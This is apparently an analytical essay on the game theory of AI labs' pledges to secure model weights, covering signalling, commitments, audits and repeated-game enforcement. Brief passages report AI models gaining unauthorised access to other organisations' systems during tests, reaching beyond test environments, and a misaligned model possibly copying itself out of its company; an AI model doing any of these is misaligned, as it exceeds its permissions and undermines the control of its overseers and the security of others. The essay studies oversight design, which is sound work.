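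Ellingsen and Östling argue that talk helps because people reason only a few steps ahead and tell the truth when they have nothing to gain by lying. A listener who thinks the speaker may be naive believes the promise, and a speaker who expects this can safely keep it. Ellingsen and Östling also quote a review of experiments with larger groups, which concludes that talk can work in those groups, but only if everyone sends a message and everyone knows about it. The Paris Call doesn't meet that condition, because Google and Meta did not sign it.

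A lab resembles the people who promised first only if it signs before making its security decisions. If it has already fixed its security budget and designed its data centres when a government invites it to sign, it resembles those who chose first, and its signature can't influence those decisions. This will often be true for the highest security levels, which take years to plan. If the labs are in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, both the theory and the Barcelona results indicate that a bare promise is worth very little.

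### What would make a signature informative

A signature would be better evidence if signing cost something. In the assurance game, gaining a rival's trust raises a lab's payoff from 0 to 3 if it means to keep the pledge, but only from 0 to 1 if it means to skimp on security. If each signatory had to spend 2 on an outside audit, a sincere lab that won its rival's trust by signing would still gain 1, while an insincere lab would lose 1.

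With g = 5 this audit fee fails, because a rival's trust is worth 5 to a lab that skimps. Any fee high enough to deter that lab would also deter a sincere one. Making labs pay for part of their security in advance would work better. If a lab has irrecoverably spent 2.5 of the 4 that security costs and its rival is careful, it gets 3 by finishing the work and only 2.5 by skimping. But much of the burden of security is delay, which a lab cannot take on in advance.

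Public pressure to sign makes signatures less informative. If a lab that refuses loses 2 from bad publicity, an insincere lab gains 3 by signing, so an audit fee of 2 no longer deters it. Governments that press every leading company to sign therefore learn less from each signature.

If the pledge takes effect only once every lab has signed, a sincere lab no longer risks a payoff of −3 by committing itself when its rival doesn't sign. It then has little reason to refuse, so refusing becomes evidence that a lab means to skimp. But the clause doesn't help identify a lab that signs and then skimps.

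For a signature to be evidence that a lab will keep its pledge, signatories who break the pledge must face a penalty. In the assurance case, a penalty of more than 1 that is sure to be applied makes signing and skimping worse than not signing, which removes Aumann's objection. In the prisoner's dilemma with g = 5, a penalty of more than 2 is enough to make a signatory keep its pledge if its rival does. The signature is then evidence even if the lab signed with bad intentions, because signing has changed the lab's incentives. California's Senate Bill 53 may have a mild version of this effect, since it holds large developers to the frameworks they publish.

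### A model of voluntary commitments

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) combines the last two devices in a model of an AI race. Two companies compete over about 100 rounds, and in each round they choose whether to take safety precautions. Precautions cost a little, and in the main example a company that skips them moves 1.5 times as fast. The companies share a small income in each round according to their speed. The first to finish wins a very large prize, which they split if they tie, but a winner that has skipped precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything.

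Because the prize is so much larger than the other amounts, which game the companies are in depends almost entirely on the risk of disaster. Han and colleagues draw boundaries at risks of about 33% and 78%, and their payoffs imply another at about 67%.

| Risk of disaster | Game | What companies tend to do without commitments or punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Deadlock | Skip precautions, and do better for it |
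| 33% to 67% | Prisoner's dilemma | Skip precautions, and do worse for it |
| 67% to 78% | Assurance game | Skip precautions, because that is risk-dominant |
| Above 78% | Assurance game | Take precautions |

Before the race, each company can offer to commit to taking precautions in every round. The commitment takes effect only if both offer it, and making it costs each company a little. Companies can follow any of five strategies:

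| Strategy | Offers to commit? | If the commitment takes effect | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep and punish | Yes | Safe, and punishes a violator | Unsafe |
| Keep only | Yes | Safe | Unsafe |
| Dishonest unsafe | Yes | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Honest unsafe | No | | Unsafe |
| Safe without committing | No | | Safe |

Punishment reduces the violator's speed, for example from 1.5 to 0.5, and also slows the punisher. In another version, an institution such as the European Union punishes violators instead. In both versions, a company that openly declines to commit goes unpunished. Han and colleagues then simulate a population of 100 companies that tend to copy whichever strategies earn more, and calculate how much of the time each strategy prevails.

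When the risk is low, honest unsafe companies prevail. At intermediate risk, companies that keep their commitments and punish violators do best. They take precautions only with a partner that has committed, so an honest unsafe company, which makes no commitment, cannot exploit them. If they can punish without setting themselves back much, they can also slow a company that breaks its commitment enough to beat it. At high risk, most companies act safely without committing to anything.

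Commitments therefore increase safe conduct mainly in the middle range, and they help most when punishing a violator greatly slows the punisher. If punishment slows both equally, using it without commitments leaves a good deal of unsafe conduct. Adding the option to commit reduces this, though some dishonest companies survive. Commitments are less necessary when punishment slows the violator a lot and the punisher only a little, but if such punishment applies to everyone, it also discourages risks that are worth taking when disaster is unlikely. Letting companies decline to commit prevents this. Punishment by an institution gives similar results, and halving its severity weakens the effect in the middle range.

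"Worth taking" here means worth taking for the companies. In the model, a disaster destroys only the risk-taker's own gains, but stolen weights could harm many people outside the race. The public may therefore want to stop some of the risk-taking that counts as beneficial in the model.

Han and colleagues also assume that a company always sees when its partner has broken a commitment. Suppose instead that the partner either notices at the start or never does, and that the risk of disaster is 50%. The model measures winnings per unit of time. If a careful company that wins the whole prize gets 1, two companies that keep their commitments get 0.5 each. An unnoticed violator finishes 1.5 times as fast and escapes disaster half the time, so it averages 0.75. If punishment does little harm to the punisher, a violator that is noticed loses the race and gets almost nothing. A company therefore gains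 on average by breaking its commitment whenever the chance of being noticed is below one in three.

If nobody ever notices when a company breaks its commitment, the commitment is cheap talk again. It is also dangerous, because companies that keep their word take precautions only with partners that have also committed, so a company that wants to exploit them has to sign.

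## What labs can see of each other's security

Anyone can read a lab's security policy on its website. It is much harder to find out whether the lab follows the policy, whether its defences would stop a serious attacker, or whether somebody has already copied its weights. A rival that relies on the policy alone may therefore trust a lab that skimps on security or distrust one that doesn't.

### Policies, measures, resistance and thefts

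| What might be seen | Who can see it | How late | How reliably |
|---|---|---|---|
| The written policy | Anyone | The day the lab publishes it | Fully, but it covers only what the lab promises |
| The measures in place | The lab and any auditors it lets in; former staff know parts | Weeks or months | Well if a measure leaves records, such as an access log |
| How well the measures withstand attack | The lab and the people it hires to attack it | At each test | Well for the flaws that testers find, poorly for the rest |
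| Whether a theft has happened | The thief; sometimes the lab or an intelligence agency | Months or years, or never | Well if somebody finds the stolen copy, poorly if nobody does |

A lab's security policy is the easiest evidence for rivals to see, but also the weakest. The hypothetical lab with eight people on a team planned for twenty had published four true statements about its security. A rival that compared those statements with its own policy would have found nothing wrong.

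An outsider needs staff lists, access logs and time inside the systems to learn which measures a lab has in place. Anyone reading the hypothetical lab's log would soon see that the second approver accepts every request within seconds. Rivals without access have to rely on the lab's suppliers and on former employees they have recruited. Their information is often out of date and may cover only a small part of the company.

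A lab can have every security measure on its list and still be vulnerable to an attacker who finds an unforeseen flaw. The most direct test is to attack the lab, but a failed attack is little evidence that the lab could stop attackers who are better than the testers. A firm of professional hackers can show that a lab falls short of SL3, but it would have to be able to imitate a leading state's hackers to show that the lab has reached SL4. A lab can also easily dispute an assessment made without inside access, as Anthropic did with RAND's.

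Thefts are the hardest to see, because a company can miss an intrusion even when it holds the records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which the company's own models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic had disclosed three of them by the end of July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed some transcripts, and the company found the fourth case, which dated from January, only in August, while assembling files for METR. Nobody stole weights in these incidents, and the transcripts recorded the models' actions. A spy would try to leave no such record, so a lab could easily take longer than seven months to notice a theft.

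### Why security is harder to show than quality

A lab can't demonstrate its security as openly as its chatbot, because a full description of its defences would help thieves get past them. Customers can try a chatbot for themselves, and reviewers can publish every test. If the hypothetical lab announced that its limits on outgoing data were six months late, both its rivals and potential thieves would learn about the delay.

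Some details are safer to publish than others. A physical limit on outgoing data still works against a thief who knows about it, but a thief who learns that a lab doesn't check its contractors knows whom to bribe. A lab could publish only its strongest measures. If this became normal, though, readers would treat silence about a measure as a sign that the lab lacked it, so the list would also reveal its weaknesses.

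Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to its safety work. Some of the information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training. Both are good reasons, but a lab that skimps on security can give them too, so an outsider who sees only the refusal can't tell whether the lab is skimping.

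### When one lab moves first

In the worked cases so far, each lab chose without seeing the other's choice. Suppose instead that Lab A decides first, and Lab B sees exactly what A has done before deciding.

| | Assurance game (g = 1) | Prisoner's dilemma (g = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| B's payoff if it matches a careful A | 3 | 3 |
| B's payoff if it skimps while A is careful | 1 | 5 |
| A's payoff if it keeps the pledge | 3, because B matches | −3, because B skimps |
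| A's payoff if it skimps | 0, because B skimps too | 0, because B skimps too |
| Result | Both keep | Both skimp |

In the assurance game, if A keeps the pledge, B does too, because B then gets 3 instead of 1. A can work this out in advance, so A keeps the pledge and both labs reach the better outcome. Neither has to punish the other or pay a fine.

In the prisoner's dilemma, B gets 5 by skimping and 3 by matching A's security, so it skimps however clearly it can see what A is doing. A would get −3 if it alone maintained its security, so it skimps too. Seeing each other's security helps only if it leads to a penalty of more than 2 for skimping.

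A rarely knows which kind of rival it has. If A goes first, it gets 3 if B matches and −3 if B doesn't, so A should go first only if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to match. In an earlier example, a 45% suspicion that B had the prisoner's dilemma payoffs was enough to make A skimp when neither could see the other's security. If B can see A's security, the same suspicion leaves a 55% chance that B will match, so A gains 0.3 on average by going first. But if there is also a 20% chance that B can't verify A's security and skimps out of caution, the chance of a match falls to 44%. A would then lose 0.36 on average by going first, so it doesn't.

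A careful lab therefore has its own reason to want good inspection, because it gains from leading only if its rivals can confirm what it has done. SL5 protection takes years to prepare, and if rivals wait for the finished result, the leader bears the cost alone until then. Rivals could follow sooner if they could check intermediate steps, such as the construction of an isolated building for the weights.

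### Five ways to show security

| Instrument | What a good result proves | What others learn |
|---|---|---|
| Certification | The lab had the listed controls when the assessor checked | That the lab passed, and against which standard |
| Penetration test | Hired attackers failed within their time limit and rules | Often only that a test took place |
| Outside audit with a redacted public report | An expert with inside access found the lab's claims sound | The conclusions and part of the evidence |
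| Government inspection | Officials, who may know how foreign spies work, found the defences adequate | Perhaps only the verdict |
| Sharing among companies | Little about whether anyone keeps a pledge | Recent attacks and how to stop them, for members only |

The value of a certificate depends on the standard behind it. A company can meet ISO 27001, a widely used international standard for managing security risks, without being able to keep out a state. A rival would learn more from an SL3 certificate, but the hypothetical lab might still pass if the assessor confirmed that two people approve each request and never checked how quickly they do it.

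In a penetration test, a lab pays hackers to try to break in. Testers posing as a bribed contractor might well get the hypothetical lab's weights out through the connection that the delayed limits should have restricted. The finding would be very useful to the lab, but it couldn't safely publish the report, which would show others how to steal the weights. The lab also sets the rules and can exclude the systems it is most worried about. A test is more convincing if an independent auditor chooses the targets and reads the full results.

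Government inspectors can draw on classified intelligence about attackers. An intelligence agency might also come across a stolen model abroad, so a government is the outsider most likely to discover a theft. But its findings reassure only those who trust it. A Chinese lab is unlikely to believe an American agency's assessment of Anthropic's security, and American labs will doubt Chinese agencies just as much.

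Sharing information about attacks mostly makes security cheaper for companies. A lab that learns how thieves attacked a rival can fix the same flaw before they exploit it again. But each company decides what to report, and a lab with prisoner's dilemma payoffs would rather hear about other labs' weaknesses than admit its own.

Security audits have to be stronger in a prisoner's dilemma than in an assurance game. In an assurance game, a careful lab wants its rivals to see its security, so it will volunteer its logs, and a fairly simple audit may be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, the inspector has to find what the lab is hiding, and will probably miss it if they look only at systems the lab has chosen, on a date the lab has agreed to.

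### What a redacted audit can show

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the closest thing to a published outside audit of a leading lab. In those reports, Anthropic argues that its models pose little danger. The reviews cover dangers other than theft, but they give some idea of how much an auditor can find that the public can't.

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, mainly because of evidence that appeared after the report, but judged the report's own evidence inadequate. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one, which someone who read only the company's summary of the survey could hardly have noticed.

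*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, relied solely on the company's internal version of the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes call their review of misalignment, the risk that models act against their developer's intentions, relatively lightweight. Reviewers with this access can see what a company has left out of its public report, but they can't check the internal report against the company's systems. A security audit would need to do both, because a company has even more reason to redact security details, and the redactions could make its protection look better than it is.

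Anthropic had the right to veto the October review and to redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues say that it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. A veto is still a serious weakness in an audit meant to reassure rivals, because a lab could block unfavourable reviews without rivals ever hearing about them.

The terms were better in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. With this wider access, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An audit of weight security could use the same terms,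 so that rivals would know whether the auditor's verdict depended on redacted evidence without learning where the weaknesses were.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature because companies don't make structured, standardised safety claims that an auditor could cleanly verify. She argues that standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. She is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, which nobody has a settled way to measure. Security is easier to audit, since an auditor can check, for example, whether a lab vets its contractors. But whether all the measures together would stop a determined state is still a matter of judgement, and the evidence behind that judgement is the most dangerous to publish.

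### Auditors' incentives

An auditor with full access can still do a poor job. Anthropic's update says that evaluators must be independent, so they cannot hold equity in the company. In October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's and was also working with SecureBio and Accenture.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had argued in September that METR would not be a real check on Anthropic, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably disqualify it. METR's willingness to publish criticism suggests that it is not too friendly to be useful, but doesn't remove the risk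 that Anthropic could revoke its access, which matters most when an auditor has found something embarrassing.

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which AI companies must buy oversight from private regulators, who do roughly what auditors would do for a security pledge. Each regulator first decides whether to invest in good detection methods, and the companies can see which kind of regulator they face before choosing whether to act safely. In the main example, a careful regulator pays a cost of 1 and catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, while a lax one pays nothing and catches nobody.

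The model compares two ways for a government to pay regulators. Under *bounty incentives*, the regulator earns 1.2 for catching an unsafe company. Under *vigilant incentives*, it receives 1.2 in any case but has to give the money back if it turns out to have missed unsafe behaviour. The regulator's average profit then depends on how companies behave:

| Companies' behaviour | Bounty: careful regulator | Bounty: lax regulator | Vigilant: careful regulator | Vigilant: lax regulator |
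|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a careful regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Bounties fail to keep companies safe when those companies adapt to their regulator, even though having the government pay only for results sounds efficient. These companies behave well under a careful regulator, which then has nobody to catch and loses its investment. Regulators learn to be lax, and the companies become unsafe again. With vigilant incentives, a careful regulator earns 0.2 from companies that adapt, while a lax one has to return its fee. This is the only case in the table where a careful regulator earns more than a lax one.

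Vigilant incentives don't keep every regulator careful. Once companies are safe out of habit, a lax regulator earns 1.2 and a careful one 0.2, so regulators become lax until unsafe behaviour returns. Bova and colleagues compare complacent regulators with the credit rating agencies before the 2007–08 financial crisis.

The scheme has a bigger problem when applied to weights, because the government can reclaim a fee only if it learns that the auditor missed something. A fee of 1.2 times the cost of careful work makes that work worthwhile only if the government learns of at least five in six misses, and it is unlikely to learn of thefts of weights that often. The government could instead re-audit some labs at random. If it re-audited one in ten and always found what the original auditor had missed, the fee would have to be more than ten times the cost of careful work. That is expensive, though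 perhaps not compared with what the labs spend on training.

The model also assumes that the government pays the regulator. If labs instead hire their own auditors, a lab that means to skimp on security will look for an auditor who won't notice, while a lab that wants its rivals' trust has a reason to choose the strictest auditor it can find. Outsiders can then learn something about a lab's intentions from its choice of auditor, as long as they can tell strict auditors from lax ones.

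### The White House accord

The leading American labs have recently promised to hire auditors, though for a different purpose. On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Trump called it morally binding and that it creates no new regulatory requirements. It commits each company to four layers of control:

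- Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone involved.

The accord gave no dates. On 3 December, after a meeting between the companies and the administration's AI task force, the White House published some. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the statement, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines:

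| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| End of December 2026 | Publish a dated plan for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum in-house standards for the controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to have independent directors meet and check whether it is complying |

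As Stan points out, the pledges are still voluntary, and there is no set date by which the auditors must finish their work. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

The accord's controls cover cybersecurity, but the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) concerns what models do rather than how labs protect them. Companies must ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The December statement has similar wording. Mascellino connects this language to incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in which models reached beyond their test environments. If a bribed employee copied a lab's weights, the lab would not have broken any of these promises.

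Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes weight security among the measures for blocking harm from a misaligned model, which might try to copy itself out of the company. An auditor who checks those measures would also learn something about protection against human thieves. The accord therefore shows how labs might build an inspection system for weights, in which an internal team tests the defences, an outsider checks the team's work and both report to the directors.

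Under the accord, the auditors' reports go to the company's own board, and nothing in the four layers requires anyone to publish them or show them to the other signatories. This is a large gap for a rival deciding whether to match, because in the first-mover example B has to be able to see A's security, and a report that only A's board reads doesn't show B anything. The four layers also include no penalty for an auditor who misses a problem.

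Both gaps could close later. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the task force's chair, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Such a body could have the auditors check the security of model weights too, and share their verdicts with its members. Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu.

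### The case against seeing more

Every additional person with access gives thieves another possible way in. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its digital keys for using publicly available models in March 2026. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an access point it had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but considered both incidents near-misses. An auditor that held notes on several labs' weaknesses would be a very attractive target, and might be easier to break into than any of the labs.

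*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, raises a less obvious objection. It models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, each giving up some of its capability to take precautions. The team with the most capability left wins, and the fewer precautions it has taken, the more likely a disaster is. In this model, the risk can rise when teams know more about one another's capabilities, or about their own.

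To see why, suppose two teams have capabilities that are each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and both consider losing the race as bad as a disaster. Full precautions set a team back by 1 and remove all the risk. If neither team knows either capability, each takes half of the full precautions, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both capabilities are public, the leading team can take precautions only up to the size of its lead, because if it took more, the other team would cut its own precautions and overtake it. The average lead is a third, so the average chance of disaster rises to 67%. Teams that know they are almost level take almost no precautions.

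This argument against showing rivals how capable a lab's models are doesn't directly apply to showing them how well the lab protects those models. A lab has more reason to hurry if it learns that a rival is close behind, but in an assurance game, it has more reason to be careful if it learns that its rival is careful.

Information about a lab's security is hard to separate from information about its models' capabilities, because companies' frameworks tie levels of security to levels of capability. If rivals learned that Google had moved to SL4, for example, they might conclude that it had, or would soon have, a model able to replace its AI research teams, and speed up their own work. Labs could avoid this by agreeing to all reach one security level by a fixed date, whatever their models could do. An inspector could then confirm the level without revealing anything about the models.

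Seeing a rival's security can also lead a lab to lower its own standard if the rival's is weak. Some companies' matching clauses allow for this, and a lab with assurance-game payoffs would lower its standard even without a clause. Suppose that 70% of labs have assurance payoffs, the rest have prisoner's dilemma payoffs, and labs compete in pairs. If labs can't see each other's security, each assurance lab puts a 70% chance on its rival keeping its pledge. That is more than the 60% it needs to keep its own, so 70% of all labs keep their pledges. If labs can see each other's security in time to respond, an assurance lab with a careless rival skimps too. Pledges then survive only in pairs where both labs have assurance payoffs, and those pairs contain 49% of all labs.

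The share of pairs in which both labs are careful is 49% in either case, so the loss is smaller than it looks. In the other pairs, a thief who needed only one good model could already take it from the careless lab. The loss is serious mainly when the careful lab's model is much better. If only half of the labs have the assurance payoffs, distrust makes every lab skimp on security when they can't see each other's, but when they can, both labs are careful in a quarter of the pairs.

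## How repeated dealings hold a pledge together, and when they fail

A lab that catches its rival skimping on security can respond in every later quarter in which the two compete. If labs expect to deal with each other for years, the fear of a response can outweigh the gain from skimping, even when each quarter on its own is a prisoner's dilemma.

The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Repeated Games* (2024) list three conditions for this kind of cooperation. Players must care enough about the future, know enough about past behaviour to reward or punish it, and make credible threats. AI labs may fall short on all three, because the race could end soon, security is hard to see, and the most obvious punishment also hurts the lab that carries it out.

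### The trigger strategy

In the prisoner's dilemma with g = 5, a lab gets 5 if only it skimps, 3 if both labs keep the pledge and 0 if both skimp. Suppose the labs face this choice every period and each follows a *trigger strategy*, keeping the pledge until it sees its rival skimp and then skimping forever.

The *continuation factor* δ is the weight that a lab gives to the next period relative to the current one. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 3 is worth 2.7 if it comes one period later and 2.43 if it comes two periods later. A lab that always keeps the pledge gets 3 every period, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. A lab that skimps gets 5 once and 0 from then on. Keeping is at least as good if 3/(1 − δ) is at least 5, so δ must be at least 0.4. The general condition is

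δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

Repetition also changes which game the labs are in. At δ = 0.9, the total payoffs to a lab are:

| | Rival uses the trigger strategy | Rival always skimps |
|---|---|---|
| Lab uses the trigger strategy | 30 | −3 |
| Lab always skimps | 5 | 0 |

These are the payoffs of an assurance game. Each quarter can therefore be a prisoner's dilemma even though the relationship as a whole is an assurance game. A lab still loses 3 if it trusts a rival that always skimps, but it gains 25 if it trusts one that doesn't, so it needs to be only 11% sure that its rival is the second kind. At δ = 0.5 it would have to be 75% sure, and below 0.4 even certainty would not be enough.

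### Late and uncertain detection

A rival can't respond to a lab's shortfall until it notices the shortfall. If that takes four periods, the lab collects 5 in each of them before its payoff drops to 0. The lab will therefore keep the pledge only if δ⁴ is at least 0.4, so δ must be at least about 0.80. If the rival takes eight periods, δ must be at least about 0.89.

A rival may also notice only by luck. Suppose it has a probability d of catching a shortfall in each period, and never raises a false alarm. By skimping for one period, a lab gains T − R = 2 and risks all its future cooperation. At δ = 0.9 that cooperation is worth 27, so a 7% chance of losing it is enough to deter the lab. At δ = 0.6 the future is worth only 4.5, and the chance of being caught has to be 44%. With P = 0, the condition is

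d ≥ (T − R)(1 − δ) / (Rδ).

The threat works less well against the partial shortfalls described earlier, where a lab does half of what it promised. Doing half gains the lab 1 a period, compared with 2 for doing nothing, but outsiders notice it only 5% of the time, compared with 50%. At δ = 0.9 the threat still deters both. At δ = 0.85 it deters a lab from doing nothing but not from doing half, because the chance of detecting the half measure would have to be at least 6%. These figures overstate how well the trigger strategy works, since they assume that a rival would abandon the pledge forever over some unfilled vacancies.

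### Too many equilibria

The trigger strategy is the standard way to prove the *folk theorem*. In the simple version in *A Folk Theorem for Discounted Repeated Games*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, sufficiently patient players can sustain any set of choices that gives each of them more than an equilibrium of the one-shot game would. They make those choices as long as everyone else does, and return to that equilibrium forever if anyone deviates.

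Unfortunately, repeated dealings can also sustain many outcomes besides full compliance. If both labs do half of what they promised, each gets 1.25 a period, and they can keep this up if δ is at least 0.5. Skimping forever is also an equilibrium, however patient the labs are, because neither gains by being the only one to keep the pledge. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber therefore point out in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* that the folk theorem shows people can cooperate but doesn't predict that they will.

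The wording of a pledge may matter more in a repeated game than in a one-shot game. If labs promise to reach SL3, each knows which of the many possible outcomes to expect and what counts as a violation. Two labs that have promised "robust" security could easily settle into doing half the work, each thinking that the other is keeping its promise.

Experiments give some idea of when people reach the better outcome. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pools data from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. After each round of a repeated game, the pair played another round with a fixed probability, which served as δ. Participants played several games, usually with a new partner each time. The table shows how many cooperated in the first round of a game.

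| | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation cannot be an equilibrium | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Cooperation can be an equilibrium | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| Cooperation is also risk-dominant | 54% | 56% | 63% |

In the labs' game, the trigger strategy risk-dominates always defecting only if δ is at least 0.625, well above the 0.4 that makes cooperation possible.

One of the pooled experiments used a game very close to the labs'. In the labs' units, its payoffs were T = 5, R = 3, P = 0 and S = −2.6. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that an estimated 76% of players always defected when the chance of continuing was 0.5, compared with 11% when it was 0.75. Cooperation was possible in both cases but risk-dominant only in the second. Labs that barely satisfy the trigger condition should therefore not count on one another to cooperate.

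People also respond more to δ as they gain experience. For a fairly similar game, the pooled data imply that raising δ from about 0.1 to 0.9 increases first-round cooperation from 20% to 81% among people playing their fifteenth game, but only from 49% to 62% among people playing their first. AI labs are playing their first game and will not get to practice. Their leaders have more time to think than students in experiments do, but they may still respond less to the value of future cooperation than the theory suggests.

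### False alarms

So far we have assumed that a lab that keeps its pledge never appears to have broken it. In practice, a leaked memo may be misleading, an auditor may make a mistake, or thieves may rob a lab that did everything it promised. Economists usually study this problem with the model in Green and Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), in which firms secretly agree to limit production.

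Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009), in *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, explain how firms can collude to limit production without seeing one another's output. The firms see only the market price, which falls if somebody overproduces or demand is weak. As long as the price stays above a certain level, they all limit production. If it drops below that level, they compete fully for a fixed time and then start limiting production again. These price wars break out even if nobody has cheated. The firms have to fight them anyway, because otherwise anyone could overproduce and blame weak demand.

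For the labs, the equivalent of a low price is a public report that somebody has broken the pledge. Suppose such a report ends cooperation for good, and has a 10% chance of appearing in each period when both labs keep the pledge and a 40% chance when one skimps. Let V be the value of the arrangement, expressed as an average payoff per period, and q the chance of a false report. Then

V = (1 − δ)R / (1 − δ(1 − q)).

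At δ = 0.9, the average payoff from keeping the pledge is 0.3/0.19, or about 1.58, compared with 3 if there were no false reports. A lab that skimps for one period gets 5 in that period, but the chance that cooperation survives falls from 90% to 60%. Its average payoff is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 0.6 × 1.58 = 1.35, which is less than 1.58, so the pledge holds. But if the chance of a report when one lab skimps is only 20%, skimping yields 1.64 and the pledge collapses. With these payoffs, a report has to be at least 14 percentage points more likely when one lab skimps than when neither does.

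The labs can do better by making the punishment temporary, as Green and Porter's firms do. With the 10% and 40% figures, four periods of mutual skimping are just enough to deter violations, and the value of the arrangement rises from 1.6 to 2.3. Punishing only after two reports in a row would raise it to 2.8 if every lab complied, but none would, because a lab with no recent report against it could skimp for a period at little risk.

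Fast reactions can also backfire. Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo note in *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring* that people who can respond quickly leave a cheater less time to profit, but may punish on the basis of too few noisy signals. In their experiment, the advantage of fast reactions disappeared when players had only noisy information about prices.

### Why thefts are poor evidence of a breach

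When the thief is a state, the chance of a reported theft is nearly the same whether or not a lab skimps on security. A lab that keeps a promise to reach SL3 is still exposed to the best state hackers, who may steal from careful and careless labs alike. They also try to hide their thefts, which makes reports rarer in both cases.

Suppose thefts were the only evidence labs had about each other, and take the earlier invented figures of a 2% yearly chance of theft for a careful lab and 10% for a careless one. If every theft were reported, the chance of a report in a given year would be about 4% with two careful labs and 12% with one careful and one careless lab. At a yearly δ of 0.9, the pledge needs a gap of about 10 points to hold, so this gap of 8 points is too small. If only one theft in five were reported, the gap would be 1.6 points, and the pledge would need 8.

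Labs therefore can't hold each other to a pledge by waiting for news of thefts, however well they behave. They need evidence about each other's security measures.

### Cooperation with imperfect information

People cope with noise better than these calculations suggest. Aoyagi and Fréchette had 240 participants, most of them students at Ohio State University, play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a 90% chance of continuing after each round. In the noisy versions, players never saw what their partner did. Instead, both saw the same number, which varied randomly around an average of 20 if both had cooperated, 18 if one had and 16 if neither had. The scores below run from 0, the payoff if both always defect, to 1, the payoff if both always cooperate.

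| Information about the partner | Highest score possible in equilibrium | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 | 0.85 |
| Low noise | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Medium noise | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| High noise | 0 | 0.47 |
| None | 0 | 0.27 |
| Exact, but with a new partner every round | 0 | 0.42 |

With medium noise, players did better than any equilibrium of the kind Aoyagi and Fréchette analysed. With high noise, they did about as well as people who met only once. But the payoffs made cooperation much easier than it would be for the labs. On the scale used for the labs' payoffs, T was 4 instead of 5, and S was about −0.3 instead of −3, so a trusting player had little to lose.

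Fudenberg and colleagues studied a different kind of noise, similar to what happens when a lab means to keep its pledge but can't hire enough staff. At Harvard, 384 people played the game, and in the main versions a computer reversed one choice in eight. Players saw what their partner had done but not what they had intended. Players cooperated 32% of the time when the payoffs ruled out a cooperative equilibrium and 49–61% of the time when the payoffs allowed one.

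Players were also slow to punish. Right after their partner's first defection, they cooperated 63–77% of the time in the versions that allowed cooperation, compared with 13–42% in comparable games without reversals. Many waited for two or three defections before responding, and these strategies did well. A 2016 project that repeated economics experiments reproduced the study's result, according to the replication record in FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*.

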